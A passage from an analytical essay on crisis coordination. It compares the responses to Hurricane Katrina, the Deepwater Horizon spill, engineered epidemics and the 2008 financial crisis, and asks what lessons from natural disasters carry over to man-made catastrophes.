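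The best-known request was for buses to evacuate people stranded in the city, many of them at the Superdome. Governor Kathleen Blanco made it on the day of the storm, and FEMA's director promised hundreds of buses. FEMA did not ask the federal transport department for them until early Wednesday, two days later, and the buses began arriving in large numbers only on Thursday. The national plan also had a provision for sending help without waiting for requests, but the secretary of homeland security never invoked it.

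Officials also disagreed about who was in charge. The White House proposed putting the National Guard and the regular army under one general, but Blanco refused to give up control of the Guard. Blanco and the president therefore commanded separate forces in the same city. Moynihan finds that conflict over leadership is likely in large or complex crises and undermines coordination. He adds that a response suffers most when the organisations at its centre lack capacity, since so many others depend on them.

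The official inquiries into Hurricane Katrina blamed every level of government. Bynander and colleagues summarize that leaders did not understand the situation or give their subordinates a sense of direction, and that fear of procedural mistakes slowed everyone down. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a House of Representatives committee, concluded that the resulting inertia caused death, injury and suffering. A Senate committee recommended abolishing FEMA and building a stronger agency in its place. Congress kept FEMA but in 2006 gave it clearer power to send help before a state asks. Moynihan notes that none of the reviews questioned the basic wisdom of the Incident Command System.

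Kapucu, Arslan and Collins (2010) used network analysis in *Examining Intergovernmental and Interorganizational Response to Catastrophic Disasters* to study the responses to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, which struck the same region weeks apart. They concluded that coordination among governments and other organisations was unsuccessful in both cases. They recommended investing in local and state capacity because local and state bodies had responded faster than federal ones.

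After Hurricane Katrina, the US Coast Guard rescued more than 33,000 people directly, using its own boats, helicopters and crews, without having to wait for a request. Coordination also worked where states had agreed on terms beforehand. Under a standing compact that settles who pays and who is liable when one state helps another, other states sent tens of thousands of soldiers and civilians to the Gulf Coast.

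Hurricane Katrina also devastated Mississippi, where state and federal officials worked through a unified command, as officials had done during Florida's hurricanes the year before. But the sea withdrew from Mississippi's coast within hours, while much of New Orleans stayed under water for weeks, so better organisation cannot fully explain why the response went better in Mississippi.

Hurricane Gustav hit Louisiana three years after Katrina. *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management* (Boin, 2009) recounts that the governor declared an emergency five days ahead and that New Orleans evacuated quickly, with only a handful of deaths attributed to the storm. But the state had prepared for another flood, and Gustav instead cut the power for nearly two weeks in Baton Rouge, the state capital and the location of its crisis centre. Hospitals, shops and petrol stations stopped working, and officials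 who thought they had escaped a disaster took days to understand the full situation. Because Gustav missed New Orleans, the low death toll is little evidence of whether the arrangements Louisiana made after Katrina would have coped with a similar storm.

### Why coordination keeps failing

After nearly every large disaster, inquiries blame poor coordination and recommend improving it, only for the next inquiry to do the same. Boin and Bynander (2015), in *Explaining success and failure in crisis coordination*, trace part of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed idea of what good coordination is. Without one, an inquiry can blame poor coordination for any bad outcome, including one caused by a shortage of boats. *Lessons We Don't Learn* reports that responders can readily predict the problems of the next major incident, including failed communications, divided command and slow deployment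 of resources. Ignorance of these problems is therefore unlikely to be why they recur.

Money and incentives are a more likely explanation for poor coordination. Boin observes that governments have to take money from existing problems, such as crime and unemployment, to prepare for disasters, and can usually do so only just after one has happened. He adds that most public organisations exist to do routine work efficiently, fairly and lawfully, but in a crisis they need to improvise and sometimes break rules. Officials can defend following procedure at an inquiry, but may lose their jobs if they break it and turn out to be wrong.

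Organisations also arrive with different ideas of what the work is. Disaster sociologists distinguish between the fire, police and ambulance services that arrive first, agencies that handle the later effects on victims' lives, charities that grow quickly by calling on volunteers, and groups that form spontaneously. Bynander and colleagues describe how these groups come to resent one another. Rescuers care about the next few hours and find officials slow, while officials worry about fairness and about who will have to account for the decisions. Volunteers leave their families to help, then find that local people did not ask them to come. Joint exercises might reduce these quarrels, but better radios would do little about them.

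A disaster that outgrows the local authorities raises the question of when a higher authority should take over. If it steps in early, it may push aside people who were coping, but if it waits, the local organisation may collapse first. *Collaborative crisis management* (Parker, Nohrstedt and colleagues, 2020) calls this the upscaling dilemma. Most of the systems it describes start the response locally, on the principle that local authorities know their area best.

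Local fire services save time by working with partners they already know, but a fire may need people they have never met. A 2014 wildfire in the Swedish county of Västmanland illustrates this dilemma. Sparks from a forestry machine started the fire, which burned about 14,000 hectares and killed one person. Sweden leaves firefighting to local services, and the county's administrative board took over command only after five days, when the fire had already spread across several municipalities. Örjan Bodin and Daniel Nohrstedt later studied how the network of responders had formed and performed, and with three colleagues they compared old and new ties among wildfire responders in Sweden and Canada. According to Parker and colleagues, it is still unclear whether organisations in a crisis fall back on familiar partners or take on new ones.

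Speed can also conflict with the claims of people whose land or homes are at stake. *Pathways of representation in network governance* (2022) used interviews and official incident reports to examine which structures gave affected groups a voice in ten of the American wildfires of 2017 that involved the most jurisdictions. A commander who takes the time to consult every landowner may lose the fire line, but landowners who feel ignored may be less willing to help next time.

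### Four mechanisms for crises that cross borders

*Managing Transboundary Crises* (Ansell, Boin and Keller, 2010) identifies four mechanisms that a response system needs when a crisis, such as a pandemic or a cyber attack, crosses borders between countries, industries or levels of government. Distributed sense-making is the ability of scattered organisations to reconcile conflicting accounts of what is happening. Networked coordination means setting up institutions that support cooperation. Surge capacity is the ability to send extra people and supplies where they are needed. Formal scaling procedures settle who decides as the crisis grows.

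Their paper was exploratory and drew on lessons from past crises, so the list organises experience and does not test a theory. Still, it fits the cases well. Louisiana's officials failed at sense-making during Gustav when they believed the danger had passed. Networked coordination worked in the interstate compact, while Västmanland lacked a scaling procedure that took effect early enough. Katrina involved failures in all four items on the list.

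Surge capacity is the coordination mechanism that goodwill can least replace. The European Union's civil protection mechanism lets a country ask the others for aircraft, rescue teams or other help. Bynander and colleagues judge that it has mostly worked well, but in 2017 it fell short when several member states had forest fires at once. Suppose ten countries each own a fleet of firefighting planes, a country with a bad fire needs twice its own fleet, and each of the others can lend half of theirs. If three countries have bad fires, they need three extra fleets, and the other seven can lend three and a half. If four do, they need four extra fleets, and the other six can lend only three.

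If each of ten countries has a 10 per cent chance of a bad fire in a given week, independently of the others, the chance that four or more have one is about 1 per cent. If a heatwave raises each country's chance to 50 per cent, the chance of four or more rises to 83 per cent. Better coordination can bring firefighting planes sooner, but it cannot increase the number available. The European Union responded to the 2017 fires with rescEU, a plan that increases capacity in the member states and at the European level.

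### When working apart helps

Most theories of coordination hold that organisations must combine their tasks into one whole, with clear responsibilities, predictable routines and a shared understanding of the aim. Wolbers and colleagues doubt that emergency services can always do this, or that they need to. Between 2010 and 2014 they observed 40 emergency exercises in the Netherlands and interviewed 56 emergency officials about those exercises and real operations. They focused on the officers commanding the fire, police and medical services at the scene.

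Wolbers and colleagues found that officers dealt with confusion in three ways: working around procedures, delegating tasks, and marking off areas of expertise. At a burning warehouse, for example, the medical officer might send the worst casualties to hospital before the joint meeting that is supposed to approve the plan. The fire officer might leave the whole evacuation to the police without asking for reports. The police might accept the fire officer's line around the unsafe area without knowing how the officer drew it. Officers then control separate parts of the response, each with their own understanding of events. The researchers argue that such fragmentation is a normal part of coordination and can be effective.

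Coordination may not improve a disaster response, because talking takes time. If three officers meet for ten minutes in every half hour, each loses a third of their time for directing their crews. A shared picture of the whole incident may not justify the lost time if the casualties need a hospital anyway.

But the study described how officers coordinated and did not compare results, so it does not show that crews who worked apart did better than crews who worked together. Exercises also leave out much of what makes a disaster hard, including exhaustion and real danger. New York's police and fire departments worked apart on September 11, which kept a vital warning from the people who needed it. Working apart seems to be more dangerous when one group's safety depends on what another group knows. Police clearing a street two blocks away don't need a briefing on the fire, but a crew inside the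 building needs to know if the roof is about to fall.

### How good the evidence is

The research covers how organisations work together in far more detail than whether people are better off as a result. Nohrstedt and colleagues searched ten academic journals for articles on collaboration in crises published between 1990 and April 2016 and found 74. In their charts, 39 of these are mainly about the process of collaborating, 17 about what leads to it and 16 about its outcomes. Their text gives different shares, 61 per cent for process and 14 per cent for outcomes, but studies of outcomes are a small minority either way.

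Only 16 of the 74 articles in the review dealt mainly with the response phase, and 38 did not concern any specific type of hazard. Sixty covered North America or Europe, seven covered Asia, and none covered Africa or South America, although many countries there suffer frequent disasters. Fifty were case studies of one or a few events. The review searched for the word "collaborative", so it missed studies that used only the word "coordination", including much of the older disaster sociology.

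Parker and colleagues tried to cover a wider range of cases by comparing seven crises from an international databank of collaborative projects. The crises were the Icelandic ash cloud that stopped European flights, earthquakes in Turkey, floods in Vietnam, a food poisoning outbreak in Germany and France, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and wildfires in Canada and Sweden. In some cases, organisations contained their conflicts, agreed on goals and met them, and improvised when something unforeseen happened. Parker and colleagues were checking whether common assumptions deserve a proper test, and they consider seven such varied cases far too few for such a test. They also warn that organisations may describe their goals afterwards in ways that make them look successful.

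Simply collecting more cases could mislead researchers, because worse disasters may attract more organisations. Suppose that joint work halves the number of deaths in every fire. Small fires that would have killed two people attract 20 organisations and kill one, while large fires that would have killed 20 attract 200 organisations and kill ten. Researchers who plotted deaths against the number of organisations would find more deaths in fires with more partners, and might conclude that collaboration was harmful. To avoid this, they would have to estimate how bad each fire would have been without the collaboration, which is hard to know.

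Exercises would let researchers separate the effect of a coordination arrangement from the severity of the event, which they cannot do with case studies. The Dutch services already hold exercises every year, so a region could randomly assign half its teams to a unified command and have the other half divide the work in the same scenario. Researchers could then compare how long each group took to reach the casualties, though an exercise would not reproduce a catastrophe.

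A few features recur in the better responses. At the Pentagon and in the Californian fires, responders knew one another, had trained in the same system and had settled who was in charge. The Coast Guard could act on its own authority with its own equipment. In Moynihan's comparison, a capable central organisation and good working relationships went with better results, while very large or fast-moving crises went with worse ones. He also recommends leaving room for people who appear in no plan, such as church volunteers. But his comparison covers only five incidents, and Katrina, which had the worst results, was by far the largest, so the size of the disaster could explain much of the apparent effect of organisation.

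Coordination depends partly on practice before the event, which is easier to arrange for a familiar danger. Craig Fugate, a former head of FEMA, wanted exercises hard enough to cause failures, so that staff could find the weak points and fix them. A fire service can test its fixes in the next fire season, but a body preparing for something that has never happened can test them only in more exercises.

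## Where the comparison between natural disasters and man-made catastrophes holds

No country has ever had to respond to an engineered pandemic, so people who plan for one draw on experience with floods and fires. They argue by analogy that coordination will limit the harm from man-made catastrophes, as it does with floods and fires, because similar bodies would carry out similar tasks, such as rescuing and treating people.

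The first premise holds only under conditions such as joint training and enough equipment, as the failures after Hurricane Katrina showed. The second premise is largely true of the emergency response, since a hospital treats burns the same way whether lightning or an arsonist started the fire. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) applies one framework to the September 11 attacks, the Asian tsunami, Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, because each forced leaders to make urgent decisions with poor information.

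A finding about natural disasters applies to man-made catastrophes only if the conditions that produced it are also present. In a flood, nearly everyone wants the water to go down, and few people gain by hiding how high it is. The next county can send boats, and the river does not adapt to flood defenses. A man-made catastrophe may lack any of these advantages.

### Consensus and conflict

Disaster sociologists, including Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, distinguished consensus crises from conflict crises. After an earthquake, a community usually agrees on what to do first and puts its quarrels aside for a while. In a riot, people disagree about what is happening and who is in the wrong, and some want it to continue.

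Natural disasters and man-made catastrophes are less distinct than their names suggest. Boin and colleagues hold that every crisis depends partly on perception, and that people may disagree about whether there is a threat. In natural disasters too, agencies quarrel over who is in charge, and later inquiries can turn into disputes over whom to punish. The distinction still matters to a coordinator deciding when to step in. Boin and colleagues advise central authorities to hold back while local groups organise themselves, but to take charge if the groups clash or cannot cope. A coordinator who expects the goodwill that follows a flood may wait too long after a man-made catastrophe, when the parties are already preparing to sue one another.

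### What changes when people make the hazard

Nobody profits from keeping a fault line under strain, but a company can profit from a man-made hazard. A chemical company that stores its stock in one huge tank instead of ten small ones saves money every year until the tank leaks, so it has reason to resist anyone who wants the tank divided. The town may side with the company because it depends on the jobs and taxes.

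The organisation that caused the harm may also be the one best able to stop it. If a faulty software update crashes the computers in a thousand hospitals, the engineers who wrote it know what they changed and can withdraw it. The government therefore cannot simply replace the company, as it might replace an incompetent relief agency.

Fear of blame makes information less reliable. A weather forecaster loses nothing by reporting the full size of a storm, but a company that reports the full size of a leak may increase its own fine. AI developers who investigate their own incidents face the same temptation to understate them.

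An attacker can adapt to the response. If terrorists learn that every city has stockpiled the same antibiotic, they can look for bacteria that resist it. Openness helps partners fit their plans together, but it also helps attackers, so coordinators have to decide which partners may see the full plan.

Regions hit by a disaster can get outside help only if other places are unharmed. Other states could send soldiers to the Gulf Coast after Katrina because the storm had not damaged them. If a computer attack shut down power grids on every continent, each country would need its own engineers, so an agreement to lend them would help little. This difference comes from the size of the disaster, not its human origin, since an enormous volcanic eruption could have the same effect.

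Agreements can help prevent man-made catastrophes, but not earthquakes, because people can decide not to build a pathogen or drill a well, or can do it more carefully.

### The Deepwater Horizon spill

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had been drilling it for BP. Eleven of the crew died, and the rig sank two days later. The top of the well lay 5,000 feet below the surface, where only remotely operated vehicles could work. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days, until 15 July.

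American law requires the company that causes an oil spill, called the responsible party, to clean it up and pay for the work, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) explains. A Coast Guard officer directs the response, but the government deliberately keeps little oil-removal equipment of its own. This spares taxpayers the cost of idle ships and leaves much of the work to people who know the site. In an ordinary year, the system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 incidents, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*.

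In response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Coast Guard formed a unified command with the affected states and BP. For the first time, it declared a "spill of national significance", which allowed it to name a national incident commander, Admiral Thad Allen. In theory, officials approved everything BP did, but some Coast Guard members answered to BP employees, according to *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up. BP also controlled the underwater vehicles and the ships above the well, so scientists who wanted to measure the leak needed BP's cooperation.

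The government could not have capped BP's well itself. *Stopping the Spill*, the commission staff's account of the attempts to cap it, draws partly on confidential interviews. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had at most five people in Houston overseeing BP's engineers, and one of them missed more than half of the daily meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior officials asked two of the agency's employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

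BP had money and could call on its rivals for advice, but its only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout was a relief well, which would take about 100 days to drill. It first tried to close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on top of the well. For nearly ten days, engineers worked one part of it through the wrong control panel, because Transocean, the rig's owner, had changed the plumbing without properly recording the change. In early May, BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the leak, but gas and seawater formed an icy slush that clogged the dome and made it float. From 26 to 28 May, BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well to force the oil back down, but that also failed.

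Part of the difficulty was that nobody in charge knew how much oil was leaking. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, the first official estimate, up to 1,000 barrels a day, apparently came from BP without supporting documents. The second, 5,000, came from a government scientist who called it very rough, yet it remained the official estimate for a month. Within a day of BP releasing a thirty-second video of the leak, three outside scientists produced much higher estimates. After a second video, one of them put the total flow at about 50,000 barrels a day. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) kept the government's final estimate of 53,000 barrels a day just before the well closed and about 4.9 million barrels in all. BP suggested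 that this total was 20 to 50 per cent too high, but *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) also found support for a rate of 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day.

The low estimates probably prolonged the spill. BP's vice-president of engineering told the commission's staff that the top kill was unlikely to work above 15,000 barrels a day. When it failed, BP decided that the mud had probably leaked out through damaged parts of the well. If so, closing the well could force oil sideways through the rock and up through the seabed, where no one could contain it, so BP and the government spent June collecting oil instead. Several government scientists later thought that the flow had just been too strong for the mud. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog, argues that the top kill would probably have succeeded, shortening the spill by 48 days, if Energy Secretary Steven Chu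 had not stopped it over the objections of BP's engineers. But the people whom the commission's staff interviewed remembered BP and the government agreeing to stop. Both the scientists' explanation and the blog's imply that the well was sounder than the people in charge believed.

BP had a financial reason to prefer low estimates of the flow. The civil penalty was $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 for gross negligence, so an extra 10,000 barrels a day over 87 days could add between $870 million and $2.6 billion to what BP owed. In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress over how much oil had been flowing. BP's incentive cannot explain the whole error, since the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day was the government's own.

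Fear of lawsuits affected the helpers too. From mid-June, the government held conference calls with BP's competitors, and one participant told the commission's staff that legal worries may have made people cautious in their advice. In July, an executive whose company owned one of BP's contractors wrote to BP opposing its plan to pump mud into the closed well, a plan that worked within days. According to BP's vice-president of engineering, the executive privately said that the letter was meant only to limit the company's liability, but the staff could not confirm this.

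BP and the government coordinated best when closing the well. After the top kill, government scientists began to check BP's plans and make it prepare for the worst case. BP fitted a tight new cap, and the two sides agreed beforehand what to do at each pressure reading once the well was shut. Below 6,000 pounds per square inch, BP would reopen the well within six hours. Above 7,500, the well could stay shut for the full 48 hours of the test. In between, it could stay shut for 24. The reading on 15 July was just over 6,600, and the government's scientific advisers concluded that oil was escaping into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. A Coast Guard admiral reminded everyone of the 24-hour rule. Overnight, a government scientist in California, working from a colleague's phone photograph of the pressure graph, found that the reading made sense without any serious leak, and the well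 stayed shut. Agreeing in advance how to respond to measurements, as Fisher and Sandberg recommend, had kept the people at the meeting from reopening the well out of fear and restarting the spill.

The analogy with natural disasters caused trouble in the response to the BP oil spill. Under the Stafford Act, the American law on disaster relief, states and localities direct the response and the federal government supports them. Under oil-spill law, a federal officer is in charge and the polluter does the work. Allen wrote in the Coast Guard's report that some state and local officials resisted federal control because they were more familiar with the hurricane model, and that the public did not trust BP to put the environment ahead of its shareholders. He called the result the "political and social nullification" of the plan. In late May, under public pressure, President Obama promised to triple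 the federal workforce, although most responders thought they already had the equipment they needed. If a hurricane had carried oil inland during the spill, two systems with opposite chains of command would have applied to the same debris.

### Two epidemics with the same spread

Suppose two viruses start in crowded cities, spread equally fast and kill the same share of patients, but one came from a bat and somebody built and released the other. Most of the people responding would do the same work in both cases. Doctors would identify cases, hospitals would share beds, firms would make vaccines and officials would try to persuade people to stay at home. Coordinators could apply what they have learned about these tasks from natural outbreaks directly to the engineered one.

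The engineered epidemic also needs a criminal investigation. Health officials want to publish patients' movements so that others can get tested, while detectives may want to keep them secret to avoid warning a suspect. If the police hold this information back for eight days, the number of cases quadruples. Police and health agencies seldom have to settle such a conflict during a natural outbreak, so they would have to practise settling it beforehand.

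The attacker might also strike again. Suppose controls cut the number of people each patient infects to 0.8. By the same sum as in the cascade model, 1,000 new infections lead to 5,000 in all, and a natural epidemic then dies out. But an attacker who infected another 1,000 people every month would add 5,000 cases each time, so the same controls would have to continue until the police made an arrest.

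If the engineered virus had escaped by accident, the laboratory might have its genetic sequence and know which drugs work against it. If the laboratory's director reported the escape eight days sooner, the response would begin with a quarter as many cases, but the director might go to prison. A coordinating body can promise to keep the report confidential, but only the state can decide whether to prosecute.

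People may not know whether an epidemic is natural or engineered. Governments argued for years over where COVID-19 came from, and suspicion alone can make a country withhold samples. So a natural outbreak can cause some of the same conflict as an engineered one, though it involves no enemy who adapts.

### How natural are natural disasters?

Defenders of the analogy can reply that both kinds of disaster are man-made. Cooke reports a common saying among disaster researchers that there is no such thing as a natural disaster, because a hazard does harm only where people are vulnerable to it. The widely used Pressure and Release model traces vulnerability through three steps. Root causes, such as unequal land distribution, lead to pressures, such as poor families crowding into a city. These create unsafe conditions, such as flimsy houses on a flood plain. The developer who sold the houses made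 a profit, and the council that allowed them may want to hide its records after the flood.

This reply is right about prevention, and it weakens any sharp division between natural and man-made disasters. In New Orleans, too, much of the harm came from levees that people had built and maintained. But it gives little reason for confidence about coordination, because research on disaster response provides little evidence on whether organisations can keep people off the flood plain. The human role in floods also does not make oil spills easier to stop. Nobody expects the authorities to stop a river, but somebody had to close the Macondo well, and the government had to rely on the company that had lost control of it.

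### What carries over at each stage

The comparison holds best for limiting the damage. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, a single centre coordinated more than 120 aircraft, and the Coast Guard credits it with preventing collisions. Responders from many organisations burned over 11 million gallons of oil at sea, which had never been done on a large scale. This kind of joint response was familiar to people used to hurricanes. But the oil burned was only about 5 per cent of the official total spilled, and the cleanup could not make up for weeks of uncontrolled flow.

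Disaster response is a poor guide to stopping a threat from spreading unless the responders can reach the source themselves. The commission's staff judged that the government did not have an effective way to oversee BP until late May, more than a month after the explosion. The oil escaped at a fairly steady rate, so each day the government spent learning did about as much harm as the day before. An epidemic that doubled every four days would grow roughly 180-fold in 30 days. Officials would need to have the expertise, and access to whoever made the hazard, before a threat like that began.

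Unlike an earthquake, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill provides some evidence about how to prevent the event that triggers a catastrophe. Graham and Reilly (2011), co-chairs of the commission that investigated the spill, told Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* that the blowout could have been prevented. Workers tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well and judged the test a success, although it showed that the seal had failed. No regulation specified how to carry out the test or what counted as passing. Many of the decisions by BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton that increased the risk also saved time and money.

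The Minerals Management Service was in a poor position to object because it collected revenue from the same leases whose safety it regulated, and political pressure had pushed it to favour revenue. Graham and Reilly wanted a separate safety regulator and an industry body modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island. They thought oil companies had good reason to police one another, since one company's disaster could ruin the reputation of all. They also insisted that the industry body would only supplement government oversight, because the companies would not reduce the risk enough without that oversight.

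## Coordination in financial crises, pandemics and ozone protection

The American government could fine and prosecute BP because the company had drilled in American waters under an American lease. Bank failures, viruses and refrigerant gases cross borders, and no government can order another to deal with them. Governments had to rely largely on agreement in the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the effort to protect the ozone layer, with very different results. One can compare the cases by asking how many actors had to cooperate, whether they agreed on the threat, who had the means to act, whether anyone could check compliance, and what happened to those who did not comply.

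These three cases are useful mainly for following how an agreement held or broke down. They cannot show how often coordination works. People study them because they are famous, and a danger that governments dealt with quietly would be left out. Even if the three had been picked at random, one clear success among them would fit a true success rate of anywhere from about 1 to 90 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The cases also cannot show which of the five answers matters most, since the ozone treaty had the advantage on nearly all of them.

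### How failure spread in 2008

In the early 2000s, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who were unlikely to repay them. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world. Many buyers protected themselves with credit default swaps, contracts under which another firm pays if a borrower defaults. Goldin and Vogel, in *Global Governance and Systemic Risk in the 21st Century*, put the market in privately traded derivatives, which include these swaps, at $100 trillion around 2000 and $600 trillion in 2007, ten times the world's annual output. Those figures are the contracts' face values, which were far more than anyone stood to lose. But firms that sold protection often bought it from others, so the same risk could change hands hundreds of times, and few people knew who would bear a loss.

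Lehman Brothers, an investment bank in New York, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The next day, a fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors back in full. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within a week, and ordinary companies that borrowed from those funds struggled to find short-term loans. Banks also stopped lending to one another because they didn't know which banks held bad mortgages.

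Wernli, Böttcher and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and governing global systemic crises in the 21st century*, compare this crisis with the COVID-19 pandemic. They distinguish simple contagion, in which one infected contact can be enough, from complex contagion, which takes several. The cascade model assumes simple contagion, but a bank run is closer to the complex kind, since a depositor may ignore one neighbour who withdraws money but join the queue after seeing twenty. A small change in conditions has only a small effect on how far simple contagion spreads, whereas complex contagion can give a system two stable states, such as calm and panic. A small push may then tip the system from one to the other, so supervisors may get very little warning.

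### What supervisors did not tell one another

Before the crisis, the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Forum and the Bank for International Settlements, a Basel-based bank for central banks, all had some responsibility for global financial stability. Goldin and Vogel point out that these bodies had no binding international standards, which left the job to national supervisors.

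The main rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, came from a committee of supervisors in Basel. Under its second agreement, Basel II, large banks estimated their own risks, which was close to self-regulation. Supervisors looked at each bank separately, which could not show them whether many banks were likely to fail together. For example, ten banks might each hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 per cent of years. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero (0.01¹⁰) if their assets are unrelated, but 1 per cent if they all own the same mortgages.

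American International Group (AIG), a huge insurer, sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, largely through a London office. State regulators supervised its American insurance companies, while the federal agency responsible for the whole group mostly dealt with savings banks. None of these regulators understood in time how much cash AIG would owe if the securities lost value.

On the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy, American officials hoped that Barclays, a British bank, would buy the firm. They learned only on the Sunday that the British regulator would not waive a rule requiring Barclays' shareholders to vote first. British officials say they had raised doubts earlier. In either case, the two governments had different ideas that weekend of whether the sale was possible. Lehman's head office also collected the group's cash in New York each evening, so its London business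 had almost no money on the morning of the bankruptcy.

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, took deposits from about 300,000 British savers through an online account, Icesave. European rules made Iceland's small supervisor mainly responsible for the bank's soundness, although British savers would suffer if it failed. When the bank failed in October 2008, Iceland protected savers at home first, and Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the bank's British assets.

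Bank supervisors had reason to keep quiet about weak banks at home, because a warning to colleagues abroad could start a run if it got out. Governments were also competing for business. Goldin and Vogel describe how politicians in London and New York kept regulation light to hold on to jobs and tax revenue. A country that tightened its rules alone would have lost banks to its rivals and still suffered when those banks failed. Before 2008, most officials also agreed that the threat of a crisis was small.

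### Stopping the spread with public money

Talks did little to stop the 2008 financial crisis from spreading until central banks and governments supplied money. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. The Fed's total assets grew from about $900 billion to more than $2.2 trillion by the end of the year. It delivered this support directly, creating the money itself and deciding who could borrow it.

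European banks had borrowed heavily in dollars, which their own central banks could not create. The Fed therefore set up swap lines with 14 other central banks, giving them dollars in exchange for their currencies. Those central banks then lent the dollars to their own banks. In December 2008 the central banks owed the Fed about $580 billion.

The central banks coordinated well. Six of them cut interest rates together on 8 October 2008. They were few, had dealt with one another for decades, and did not need a parliament's approval. But their agreement would have achieved little if none of them had been able to create dollars. The swap lines also settled who would bear the losses, an awkward question in any joint rescue, because each central bank had to repay the Federal Reserve even if its own banks failed to repay the dollars it had lent them.

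Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg faced that question when Fortis, a bank with large businesses in all three countries, ran into trouble. On 28 September they agreed to jointly invest €11.2 billion in the bank. By 3 October the plan had collapsed, and the Dutch government had bought the Dutch businesses.

*Regulating Ex Post* (Anabtawi and Schwarcz, 2013) argues that financial systems will always need rescues because prevention cannot stop every failure. The industry lobbies against complete rules, and very tight rules discourage useful risk-taking and push business to less regulated places. Anabtawi and Schwarcz therefore want safety nets that absorb the losses of a failing firm or market, and measures that break the links through which failure spreads, for example by loosening tight coupling. They accept that rescues encourage recklessness, burden taxpayers and sometimes prove unnecessary,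 but judge these drawbacks manageable.

The 2008 financial crisis supports the case for safety nets, but it provides less evidence that their drawbacks are manageable. Banks that expect a rescue may take more risks for years afterwards, and nobody can observe how carefully they would have behaved if they had not expected one.

### The Financial Stability Board and the rules after 2008

In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, replaced the Financial Stability Forum with the Financial Stability Board. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen countries, along with international bodies. The board resembles what Provan and Kenis call a network administrative organisation, with a small staff in Basel and a charter that creates no legal obligations. It coordinates national rules, reviews how members carry them out, and publishes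 a yearly list of about thirty banks whose failure could spread worldwide.

The Basel committee wrote tougher standards, known as Basel III. A bank now needs common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, worth at least 7 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, up from 2 per cent. Banks on the board's list need more. Large banks must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and the biggest must help regulators plan how to wind them up.

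Neither body can punish a country that ignores these standards. The Basel Committee does check whether national rules match them, and in 2014 it graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade. The grade embarrassed the EU but had no legal effect, and European banks kept operating under the same rules.

In 2021 the board's own evaluation concluded that the reforms had made the largest banks more resilient and easier to wind up, and that the benefits exceeded the costs. A harder test came on 9 March 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology firms, withdrew $42 billion. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, customers had asked for another $100 billion. The two-day run suggested that the 30-day standard was optimistic, though American lawmakers and regulators had already released banks of that size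 from the full standard. The government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit.

Credit Suisse, by contrast, was on the board's list and met its capital requirements. The Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up but instead arranged its sale to UBS, a rival, over a weekend, with large loans from the Swiss central bank and a state guarantee against some of the losses. Only a handful of banks failed that spring, as one would expect if the new rules worked, but governments and central banks stepped in within days, so it is impossible to say how far the trouble would otherwise have spread.

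### Preparing for a crash as for a flood

In *Don't Call It a Failure*, Castellano argues that these two cases reflect a misunderstanding of financial crises. Regulators treat systemic risk as a market failure, a departure from a healthy equilibrium, and respond to each crisis with new rules. In Castellano's view, crises come from the same interactions that make finance useful, such as turning short-term deposits into long-term loans. Law is also part of the system, because firms adapt to each rule and create new risks, so both loosening and tightening rules can do harm. Castellano cites the Federal Reserve on how looser rules contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's problems, and the Swiss central bank on how strict requirements contributed to Credit Suisse's.

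Castellano recommends that financial authorities copy disaster governance, in particular the Sendai Framework, a 2015 United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk that covers both natural and man-made hazards. They would assume that crises recur and plan for prevention, preparedness, emergency response and recovery. They would also decide in advance who does what and how to communicate with one another and the public.

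Settling responsibilities in advance would have helped during the Lehman weekend and the Fortis negotiations. However, some of the proposal already exists, since winding-up plans are a form of preparedness and central bank lending is an emergency response. The record of disaster governance is also hard to interpret. Castellano reports that disasters killed 74,000 people and caused $250 billion in losses in 2023, compared with yearly averages of 40,000 deaths and $180 billion over the previous three decades. These figures do not show that the model works, though a single year proves little and losses also grow as people build more in dangerous places.

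The comparison also fails when people react to the preparations. A flood drill does not make a flood more likely, but depositors who hear that regulators are rehearsing their bank's collapse may withdraw their money. Financial authorities would have to prepare partly in secret, which would limit the whole-of-society involvement that Castellano wants.

### The duty to report an outbreak

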